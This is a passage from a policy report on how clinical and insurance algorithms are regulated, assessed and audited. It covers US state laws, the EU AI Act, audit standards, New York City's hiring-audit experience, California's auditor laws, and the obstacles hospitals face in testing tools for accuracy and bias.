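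| Law | Main duty | Does it require repeated checks of the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A physician or other qualified professional, not an algorithm, must decide whether care is medically necessary | Yes, periodically |
| Maryland HB 820 | An insurer's AI may not refuse, delay or change care | Yes, at least every quarter |
| Texas SB 815 | Companies that review treatment requests may not use an automated system to refuse them | No, but the state may audit the system |
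| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must personally review refusals based on medical necessity | No |
| California AB 3030 | Providers must label AI-written messages about patients' health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | No |
| Texas HB 149 | Providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care | No |

Two of the six require a form of audit, but they leave it to the insurer and set no measure of accuracy or fairness. They do ban discrimination and let the state inspect the tool. The other four rely on human decisions or disclosure. None of the six requires an impact assessment before an insurer or hospital starts using an algorithm.

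Medicare's WISeR pilot suggests that human review can matter a great deal to individual patients, but doctors did little to correct the biased score examined in the 2019 audit. A law that requires a doctor's name on every refusal doesn't help patients whom an algorithm never selects for a programme, because they never receive a refusal.

### How the European Union treats medical AI

The EU's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, has two routes into its "high-risk" category. The first covers AI that is part of a regulated product, or is one itself, if an outside body has to check that product before sale. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients qualifies, because EU device law usually puts it in a class that needs such a check. The second route is a list of sensitive uses. In healthcare, the list includes systems that:

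- decide who is eligible for public healthcare services, when a public authority uses them or someone uses them on its behalf;
- assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance;
- prioritise emergency calls or sort emergency patients by urgency.

For high-risk medical devices, the developer has most of the duties. It must manage risks, examine its data for possible bias, keep technical records, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs. These duties are useful, but they don't amount to an assessment of how the tool will affect a particular hospital's patients.

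Article 27 requires that kind of assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only for the listed uses. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, which can include private hospitals. Insurers that use AI to price life or health cover must also complete one. Before first using the system, the organisation has to describe:

1. how it will use the system, and for what purpose;
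2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
4. what specific harms those people could suffer;
5. how staff will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The organisation then sends the results to a national regulator on a standard form. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the developer, and can build on a data protection assessment that covers some of the same requirements. Article 27 does not require the organisation to consult patients, nor does it give the regulator a formal power to approve or refuse the plan. Under Data & Society's definition of accountability, the regulator would be a weak forum unless it used its other powers to ask questions.

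Because the two routes are separate, a hospital would not need an Article 27 assessment for the hip-fracture model described earlier, even though the model would be high-risk as a medical device. The same would usually be true of a sepsis alert on a general ward. A public hospital that used a similar model to decide which emergency patients to see first would have to assess the effects on their rights, although a missed case could be just as harmful on the ward.

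The original start dates were August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, including the Article 27 duty, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates in a package known as the digital omnibus. Under the proposal, the rules would take effect no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU institutions reached a political agreement on a delay. Under the Commission's timetable, a hospital might not have to complete an Article 27 assessment until December 2027.

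The duties on medical devices could shrink further. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Any equivalent safeguards would then have to come from device law.

South Korea's law is less strict. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, counts medical devices and parts of healthcare as "high-impact" uses of AI. Companies that offer AI for these uses must make an effort to assess its effects on people's rights beforehand. That gives regulators little to enforce, but government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed, so companies that want to sell to them have a reason to do an assessment.

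### The argument over mandates

Supporters of a mandate argue that too few organisations assess their algorithms voluntarily, and the record of voluntary schemes partly supports them. The NHS trial has produced no published assessment, and hospitals in the emergency-medicine review had not set a minimum accuracy for each patient group. A legal duty would remove the financial advantage hospitals gain by not checking for bias, since checking costs money and may reveal a problem they then have to fix.

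A mandate can also provide the outside forum that Data & Society recommends. Consumer groups want regulators to use their powers more firmly. In October 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules under Colorado's new act. An EPIC lawyer testified that many of the draft rules would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

Business groups object mainly to the cost. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, criticized Colorado for publishing no estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The draft rules concerned notices and human review, which are lighter requirements than the yearly assessments Colorado had abandoned. The sponsors of the 2026 act also argued for moderation, and one said in a statement from the Colorado Senate Democrats that the bill would protect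 consumers without being "onerous" for companies.

The cost objection is strongest for small clinics, which may have nobody who can judge a statistical model. But a law can reduce that burden. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, let one assessment cover a group of comparable systems, accepted similar assessments done under other laws, and allowed some small organisations to rely on the developer's work. Cost is a weaker reason to exempt a large hospital group, especially one that already has staff who build or test models.

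Another objection is that new rules duplicate existing ones. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the state's draft privacy rules conflicted with existing legal rights and exemptions. In healthcare, a developer could reasonably complain if two agencies wanted the same evidence about the same product in different formats. But Colorado and the EU both accept device review in place of asking how a particular hospital will use a product, even though the review does not cover that.

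The Trump administration objects to differences between states' rules. A company that sells one sepsis alert in all 50 states would find a single rule easier to follow, and federal law could provide one by requiring a common assessment. So far, however, the administration has tried to stop the states' rules while HHS has removed the federal model card requirement, so the likely result is fewer duties everywhere.

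Critics also say that governments are setting requirements before anyone has agreed how to meet them. The European Commission gave the late arrival of technical standards as a reason for delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The critics' objection is a good argument against requiring hospitals to pass a fairness test that nobody has defined, but a weaker one against requiring them to record what a tool predicts, whom it could harm and who is responsible for checking it. Hospitals can record these without a technical standard.

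## Why there are few agreed standards and few qualified auditors

An auditor needs a technical standard to conclude that a tool is good enough, although a hospital can record what the tool predicts without one. Lam and colleagues note that audits meant to show compliance still lack defined norms and standard practice. The field has grown anyway, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) lists 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work. It warns that without shared standards, outsiders will find it hard to verify a company's claim that its product has been audited.

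### What financial auditors can rely on

Financial auditing is the usual comparison, and it shows how much is missing:

| | Audit of a listed company's accounts | Audit of a clinical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Common accounting and auditing rules | Several voluntary guides, mostly about process |
| Auditor | A licensed accountant at a registered firm | Anyone who offers the service |
| Access | The company must open its books | Usually depends on the vendor or hospital |
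| Liability | Regulators can punish a bad audit, and investors can sometimes sue | Little beyond the terms of the contract |
| Reader | Investors and lenders who rely on the report | Often nobody outside the organisation |

Investors read a financial auditor's opinion before they risk their money, so a company cannot easily go without an audit. Hospitals could put similar pressure on vendors by refusing to buy a sepsis alert without an independent audit report. If a hospital tests the alert only after buying it, the hospital itself is the main reader of the results.

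Financial auditing acquired some of these features only after it had failed badly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning consulting fees from it, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients.

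*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit systems, including those for organic food, children's products and nursing homes. All of them give auditors some access to confidential information. In every system where the audited company chooses and pays a third-party auditor, the auditor must be accredited. Algorithmic auditors generally have neither guaranteed access nor a body that accredits them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

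Auditors tend to be more lenient when the audited company chooses and pays them. *Outsider Oversight* describes a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the firms they inspected, paid them. Car owners favour lenient inspectors when they can choose. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were also more lenient towards factories they had inspected before.

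None of this evidence comes from clinical algorithms, but a similar problem has appeared in hiring software. The vendor HireVue commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled its scope, and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Readers cannot easily tell whether such an audit is technically sound.

Some auditors defend a closer relationship with clients. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York City's hiring audits. One auditor had needed to help clients manage their data better before being able to audit them well. Others thought that anyone who advises a client should not call themselves an auditor. Two pointed out that Sarbanes-Oxley would forbid some of the extra services that algorithmic auditors sell.

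Auditors who already know a hospital have an advantage, because a newcomer may need months to understand its records. For this reason, the evidence on making companies change auditors regularly is mixed. Changing who pays has stronger support. Hospitals that use the same sepsis alert could pay into a fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor. This would share the cost and prevent the vendor from picking a lenient auditor, although each hospital would still need some local validation.

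### The main candidates for a standard

Several organisations have written standards or guidance that a hospital or vendor could use:

| Document | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | How to organise and document an impact assessment | Whether the effects are acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation should manage its AI | Whether any particular tool works |
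| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | What the bodies that certify against 42001 must be able to do | Who is competent to test a clinical tool |
| STANDING Together (2024) | How to describe health data and look for groups at risk | How large a difference between groups is too large |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | What a hospital's oversight of AI should include | Which tests a tool must pass |

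The first three come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so an organisation cannot fail it. It covers when to assess a system, who should take part, whom the system could affect, and what to write down. Each organisation decides which uses are sensitive enough to need special care.

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work, and correct problems. It can pay an outside body to certify that it does. The certificate applies to this management system, so a company could hold one while selling an alert that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, as long as it had followed its procedures for finding and handling the weakness.

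ISO/IEC 42006 covers certifiers' competence and how they conduct audits. It brings the field a little closer to financial auditing, because an accreditation body can use it to check whether a certifier is fit to do the work. But it covers skill in auditing management systems, and the audit of the hip-fracture model also needed a radiologist.

STANDING Together is an international project on bias in health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop its 29 recommendations. The project recommends that people who publish datasets state whom the data include, who is missing, and what biases they know of. It also recommends that people who use the data to build or test a tool identify groups at risk of harm and compare the tool's performance in those groups.

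This could reveal that a skin-cancer model was trained mostly on fair-skinned patients. It would be less likely to reveal label bias like that in the cost-based algorithm from the 2019 audit, because a team could describe its patients and compare groups without asking whether cost was the right outcome to predict.

### Certifying hospitals instead of tools

The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits American hospitals, has more influence over their daily practice than ISO does. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). The partners planned to offer guidance, practical handbooks and a certificate.

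The Joint Commission and CHAI published the guidance in September 2025. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe it as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It covers governance, privacy, data security, the reporting of safety problems, and the assessment of risk and bias. CHAI's more detailed playbooks followed in 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the playbooks' subjects include impact assessments and the oversight of vendors.

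The Joint Commission launched its voluntary certification a week after CHAI released the playbooks, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists governance, data management, monitoring, and the reduction of risk and bias among the programme's five areas, and notes that the programme does not certify individual products. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey hospital group, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

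Joint Commission leaders told the trade press that they had designed the programme for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). That is a sensible aim for rules about responsibility and record-keeping, but it would be much harder to achieve if the certificate required every clinic to compare a tool's sensitivity between groups, which can take thousands of patients.

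Other bodies have started similar programmes. URAC, another health accreditor, gave its first three AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). In December the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation for radiology facilities that will examine how they govern, introduce and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Hospitals may soon be able to choose between several certificates, and patients will have little way of knowing how they differ.

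### Process standards and pass marks

The documents in the table are mostly process standards, which describe the work an organisation should do. None sets a general pass mark for the results a tool must achieve, such as a minimum sensitivity in every group.

There are good reasons to be cautious about setting limits. Missing a case of sepsis is far more dangerous than failing to offer someone an extra appointment, so tools for these two tasks could not share one limit. Fairness measures can also conflict, and a small hospital may have too few patients to tell whether it has met the limit. Companies might tune their products to pass the test without improving care.

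A process standard has a serious weakness, however. A hospital could comply with it even if it found that an alert misses twice as many cases in one group, recorded the result, named a person responsible, and kept using the alert. Hospitals can reduce this problem by setting their own limit for each tool before testing it and saying what they will do if the tool exceeds it. An outside auditor could then check whether the limit was reasonable and whether the hospital acted on the result.

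### The plan for assurance laboratories

CHAI's best-known plan was to have the tools tested by a national network of "assurance laboratories". People from the coalition and two senior federal officials, one from ONC and one from the FDA, proposed the network in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. Each laboratory, perhaps at a large academic hospital, would test developers' models on its own patient data and report the results in a common format. Other hospitals could use the reports to compare products before buying.

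Under the plan, laboratories would have the patient records that outside auditors usually lack, and buyers would rely on the laboratories' reports. A small hospital could use the results without employing a statistician, but it would still need to test the model on its own patients.

Critics objected that the likely testers had conflicts of interest. CHAI's members included Microsoft, Google and the Mayo Clinic, and many large academic hospitals build AI tools or invest in companies that do. A start-up might have had to submit its product to an institution developing a rival. In 2024 Republican members of Congress raised this concern and warned that large companies could capture the regulation of their industry.

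CHAI responded with draft rules that would have made laboratories disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure helps a buyer decide how far to trust a report, but it does not remove the incentive. The environmental trial suggests a better remedy: a neutral body assigns each product to a laboratory and pays for the test from a common fund. Even then, the laboratories would need to be separate from their hospitals' AI businesses.

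The political objection continued under President Trump. In 2025, HHS leaders publicly distanced the department from CHAI and expressed concern that established companies would use it to control smaller competitors. The laboratories lost their best prospect of federal recognition, and it is unclear whether any of them now tests products as the 2023 article proposed. CHAI's newer work with the Joint Commission examines how hospitals manage AI rather than the products themselves, so it avoids the question of who should judge a rival's product.

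### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law that requires algorithmic audits. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on their websites, and notify applicants. The law does not cover healthcare decisions, but it shows what can happen when a government requires audits before there is agreement on who should do them.

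The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. American employment practice commonly treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under what is known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet that threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

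In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the published audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Acting as job applicants, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and job listings. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants, including 11 with both.

The study does not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a visible report might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might have posted the report where nobody could find it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that has broken the law from one that has no duty under it.

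Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the first reports were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor result could help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and the city seldom looked for violations.

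*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later covered a larger collection of 44 reports, found by November 2024, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is low.

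Some of the audits provided little useful evidence. The law lets auditors use artificial data when there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Other auditors combined data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

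Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. The same method works for a hospital. If *n* patients in a group have sepsis, the alert catches *c* of them, and another *x* patients with sepsis have no recorded race, the group's true sensitivity must be between

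*c* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*c* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the alert catches 40 of the 50 sepsis patients whom the hospital has recorded as Black, and the race of another 25 sepsis patients is unknown. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be as low as 53% or as high as 87%. Those extremes are unlikely because they require all 25 patients to be Black. Still, the hospital cannot rule out a serious problem until it has better records.

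### Too few auditors, and a regulator that missed problems

The 44 reports came from only 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half of the reports. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds that included statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. No licence or exam determined which backgrounds qualified someone to do an audit. Some employers had another department in the same company do the audit and called it independent.

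Larger firms may expand the supply of auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, venture capital and standards bodies. More auditors would add capacity, but firms that compete for the same clients have a reason to be lenient.

The city's own checks were weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department. The department had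 also failed to consult the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

### Which lessons apply to hospitals

Many of the difficulties in New York would also arise in hospitals. If a law covered only tools that "substantially" influence a decision, a hospital could argue that its sepsis alert was exempt because nurses are free to ignore it. California's privacy rules already leave room for this argument. A better law would make hospitals list all their clinical algorithms, including those they consider exempt, and give a reason for each exemption. Outsiders could then tell whether a missing audit had been required.

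New York also put the legal duty on employers, although vendors held much of the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors' secrecy and confidentiality agreements had obstructed their work. A hospital has an advantage because it holds its own patients' records, but it still needs the vendor to explain the label and report changes in the model. A law should therefore give vendors duties too.

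Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public collection of all audits, a standard format, and a ban on replacing old reports with new ones. All three would be useful in healthcare. If hundreds of hospitals used the same alert, a regulator could combine their results and detect a gap that no single hospital had enough patients to find.

The hiring law's measure should not be copied. A good sepsis alert will select more patients from a group that has more sepsis, so unequal selection rates may be correct. Applying employment law's four-fifths rule of thumb to sensitivity would not solve the problem either. An alert that caught 80% of cases in one group and 64% in another would pass with a ratio of 0.8, yet it would miss 20 of every 100 cases in the first group and 36 in the second. Doctors and patients would have to decide whether that was tolerable for sepsis.

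### California's law on independent verifiers

California has started by regulating auditors rather than audits. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply for this status, what criteria they must meet, and when they can lose it. Under the text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must draw on existing standards and consult auditors, companies, universities and consumer groups.

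The law states that nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. Its author's office in the California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework.

A verifier must be free of the audited company's control and may not accept a fee that depends on the result, though it may accept payment from the company at market rates. These rules are stricter than New York's practice, but they still let companies pay their own auditors, which produced less accurate reports in the environmental trial. Each verifier must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and funding. The law does not require it to publish its audits.

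An earlier version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This reduces the incentive to get an audit, but it also protects patients from a lenient auditor whose certificate might have blocked their claim.

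A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

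SB 813 does not mention healthcare, but its definition of AI is broad enough to include a sepsis alert based on machine learning, so a hospital or vendor could ask a recognised verifier to assess one. The register could matter more to health insurers. California already requires them to periodically review the algorithms they use in decisions about medical necessity, and an outside firm that checked their compliance would probably have to register. A firm that a hospital hired only to measure an alert's accuracy probably would not have to, because no state law requires that test.

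Under AB 1405, as CalMatters summarises it, registered auditors will pay a yearly fee and receive a number, and the public will be able to report misconduct. A hospital could use the register to avoid auditors with a record of complaints, but it would still have to find out for itself whether an auditor knew enough medicine to recognise a dangerous error.

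## What stops hospitals from assessing the tools they use

An American hospital does not need a registered auditor to test a tool on its own patients, and many hospitals say they already run such tests. The best national evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey in a *Health Affairs* paper. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, such as sepsis alerts and tools that predict missed appointments. Of those, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing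 their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

The 44% figure counts only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models for bias, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which used the same survey. The paper found that 73% had tested at least a few. By 2024, the share that had tested most or all had risen to 57%.

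| Type of hospital | Use predictive models, 2024 | Test most or all for accuracy, 2024 | Test most or all for bias, 2023 | Test most or all for bias, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All hospitals | 71% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a larger system | 86% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

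The testing figures cover only hospitals that use predictive models. Almost all the improvement came from hospitals in larger systems, so their lead over independent hospitals in testing for bias grew from 16 to 31 percentage points.

Even so, most untested use is in hospital systems, because their hospitals are much more likely to use predictive models. Among hospitals in systems, 86% use predictive models, and about 33% of all system hospitals use them without reporting that they test most of them for bias. Among independent hospitals, the figures are 37% and about 26%. Since roughly 69% of hospitals belong to systems, system hospitals make up about three-quarters of those that use models without reporting bias tests for most of them. A lack of money at small hospitals therefore cannot fully explain the lack of testing.

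The survey probably makes testing look more thorough than it is. Hospitals report on themselves, and only about half responded in 2024. A hospital can count a test that used data from anywhere in its health system, although the same sepsis model may need very different thresholds at different sites. The question about bias does not specify which groups to compare, so a hospital could answer yes after comparing only men and women.

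Hospitals' use of AI has since grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write notes. The share with generative AI built into their record systems was 61%, up from 31.5% a year earlier. The American Hospital Association also asked hospitals whether they had tested their generative tools, in its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), but that paper does not report the answers.

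Some hospitals adopted generative AI before they routinely tested the predictive models they already had. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 47% of hospitals with predictive models tested most of them for accuracy and bias and monitored them afterwards. About a third did none of this for most of their models, and 28% of those hospitals already used generative AI.

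### Money and staff

To review a tool, a hospital has to pay an analyst to link the tool's scores to patients' records, clinicians to decide what counts as a correct prediction, and managers to act on the results. The national survey does not measure how much time or money this takes. A fuller procedure, such as the HEAAL equity assessment described in the next section, takes more work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's estimate of £3,800 to £5,500 per project covered mainly the patients' part of an impact assessment. Some costs fall in later reviews, because an analyst can reuse much of the code after a software update.

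Budgets are a rough guide to what hospitals can afford. In a late 2025 survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book, the median share of 2026 IT quality or safety budgets set aside for AI governance and safety was 4.2% (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals.

Suppose a small hospital has a budget of $300,000 and a large system has $10 million. At the median rates, the small hospital would spend $6,900, which might pay an analyst for a few weeks, and the large system would spend $680,000, which could support a permanent team. These rates do not show how much hospitals need to spend. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* claims that two or three more percentage points could drastically improve hospitals' readiness, but a survey of budgets cannot establish this.

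Skipping tests can also be expensive. In the same survey, 70% of respondents had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of poorly chosen measures of success, a poor fit with how staff work, or gaps in the data. An assessment before the pilot could have caught some of these problems.

Hospitals also need people who know how to check for unequal performance. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) surveyed 73 researchers who worked with machine learning and public health in the Netherlands, 20 of them at hospitals. About 70% had received little or no training in algorithmic fairness, and none named internal training as a way of keeping up with the subject. The sample was small and not representative, but the respondents already worked with models, and a hospital that only buys software may have nobody with that experience.

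### Are audits too expensive?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, dispute that cost is the main obstacle. They reviewed audits and lighter assessments that their organisation, Eticas, had carried out in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They report that small teams with modest budgets found significant problems in every system they examined.

One of these systems was Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. For an audit commissioned by the Inter-American Development Bank, Eticas interviewed developers and clinicians and analysed 2,874 patient records from one hospital. The system predicted death in hospital for 26.2% of women, of whom 12.3% died, and for 31.2% of men, of whom 17.4% died. The developers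 had made it overpredict so that it would miss fewer patients.

Its alerts were much less reliable for young women than for young men. Among patients aged 18 to 39, they were correct for 67.9% of the men flagged but only 39.3% of the women. The system also missed a disproportionate share of the women in this age group who died. The auditors recommended warning staff, recalibrating the system and publishing its error rates for each group. Few young patients die in hospital, so a larger study would have to confirm the size of the gap, but one hospital's records were enough to identify a group that needed further study.

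Galdon Clavell and Magaard's broader claim warrants caution. Eticas carries out audits for clients, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, so both have an interest in showing that audits are useful and affordable. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't give the price of any of the audits. They also attribute the low cost partly to experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments, and a hospital starting its first audit would not have that experience.

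It is also not very surprising that the audits found a problem every time, since the problems ranged from biased predictions to incomplete documentation and almost any complex system has something an auditor could improve. Thirteen of the systems received only light assessments, and the teams behind them had agreed to share their code and data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe only one hospital tool, Robot Laura, in detail.

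Galdon Clavell and Magaard's evidence shows that a useful first audit doesn't have to be a huge project. A large American health system with its own analysts could repeat most of the Robot Laura audit on its own records, so cost is a weak excuse for not doing one. Cost better explains why an independent hospital with no analyst doesn't audit its tools. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the lack of audits a funding problem, because even a cheap audit doesn't happen if nobody has to pay for it. For example, Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, or about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

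### Missing patients and missing records

A hospital with too few patients cannot assess a tool quickly, even with more money. A critical access hospital has at most 25 beds. If every bed were always full and patients stayed four days on average, it would admit about 2,300 people a year. Detecting the ten-point gap in a sepsis alert's sensitivity in the earlier example required about 5,900 patients in each group. Even if the two groups were the same size, this hospital would need about five years to admit that many. By then, the vendor would probably have updated the alert.

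Even larger hospitals have too few patients in some groups to assess how well a tool works for them. The Robot Laura audit left out children because the data included only a handful. This was statistically sensible, but staff cannot assume that the audit's results apply to children.

A hospital may also have enough patients but not know which group they belong to, as in the hip-fracture audit. Language and disability can be hard to study too if staff mention a patient's interpreter or hearing loss only in written notes. An analyst would have to search the notes, and would still miss patients whose needs nobody recorded.

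A hospital that leaves a sensitive trait such as race out of a model's inputs still needs to record it to check the model's results. Eticas audited a national system in Latin America that scored children's risk of harm, and found higher scores for indigenous children even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out made the gap harder to monitor. Patients may be more willing to disclose their ethnic background or a disability if the hospital explains why it is asking and restricts access to the answers.

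### What the vendor controls

In 2025, 74% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their record system, and 53% of all hospitals had Epic's record system, according to Richwine and colleagues. A hospital unhappy with one model can switch it off, but it cannot easily threaten to replace its record system, which limits its power to demand changes or more information.

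Hospitals that rely on a large vendor can test more than others do. Among hospitals that used predictive models in the 2024 survey, 64% of those with the leading vendor's record system tested most of their models for bias, compared with 45% of those with other record systems. This may be because the leading vendor's customers are larger and richer. It may also be easier to test a model when its scores and the patients' records are already in the same system.

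Trade secrecy hinders some kinds of audit more than others. A hospital can test a model without seeing its code, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's model. But without the vendor's help, the hospital may not know which label the developer trained the model to predict, when the model changed, or how to fix an error. In Black Book's survey, 80% of hospital leaders said vendors' claims were hard to verify without formal AI governance. The federal HTI-5 rule will make verification harder by ending the requirement for model cards.

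Published information can make up for some of the missing access. In Argentina, university researchers used a published description to reconstruct a system for predicting teenage pregnancy, and found contaminated training data and bias. Amnesty International could not finish its audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access.

A vendor's contract might also forbid a hospital from publishing test results, or require the vendor's permission first. There is little public evidence of how common such terms are, so it is hard to say how much testing they prevent. Hospitals have the most power to remove these terms before they sign the contract.

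### Who pays and who benefits

When the University of Michigan published its test of Epic's sepsis model, hundreds of other hospitals could learn from it for free. Each hospital has a reason to wait for another to test a tool first. Insurers generally pay hospitals to treat patients, not to test software, so the cost of testing comes out of the hospital's own budget. The main benefit goes to patients, such as those whose sepsis the alert would otherwise have missed.

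Galdon Clavell and Magaard found a similar problem in their 13 lighter assessments. The developers cooperated, but those who fixed the faults in their tools got no certificate, no advantage in winning contracts and no better access to funding.

Fear of liability could also discourage a hospital from testing its tools. If a hospital records that an alert misses sepsis more often in one group of patients but keeps using the alert, an injured patient's lawyer could cite the record as proof that the hospital knew. A hospital that never tested the alert would have no such record, although the lawyer could argue that it should have tested. It is unclear how often this fear stops hospitals from testing. New York's hiring audits provide indirect evidence, since some employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

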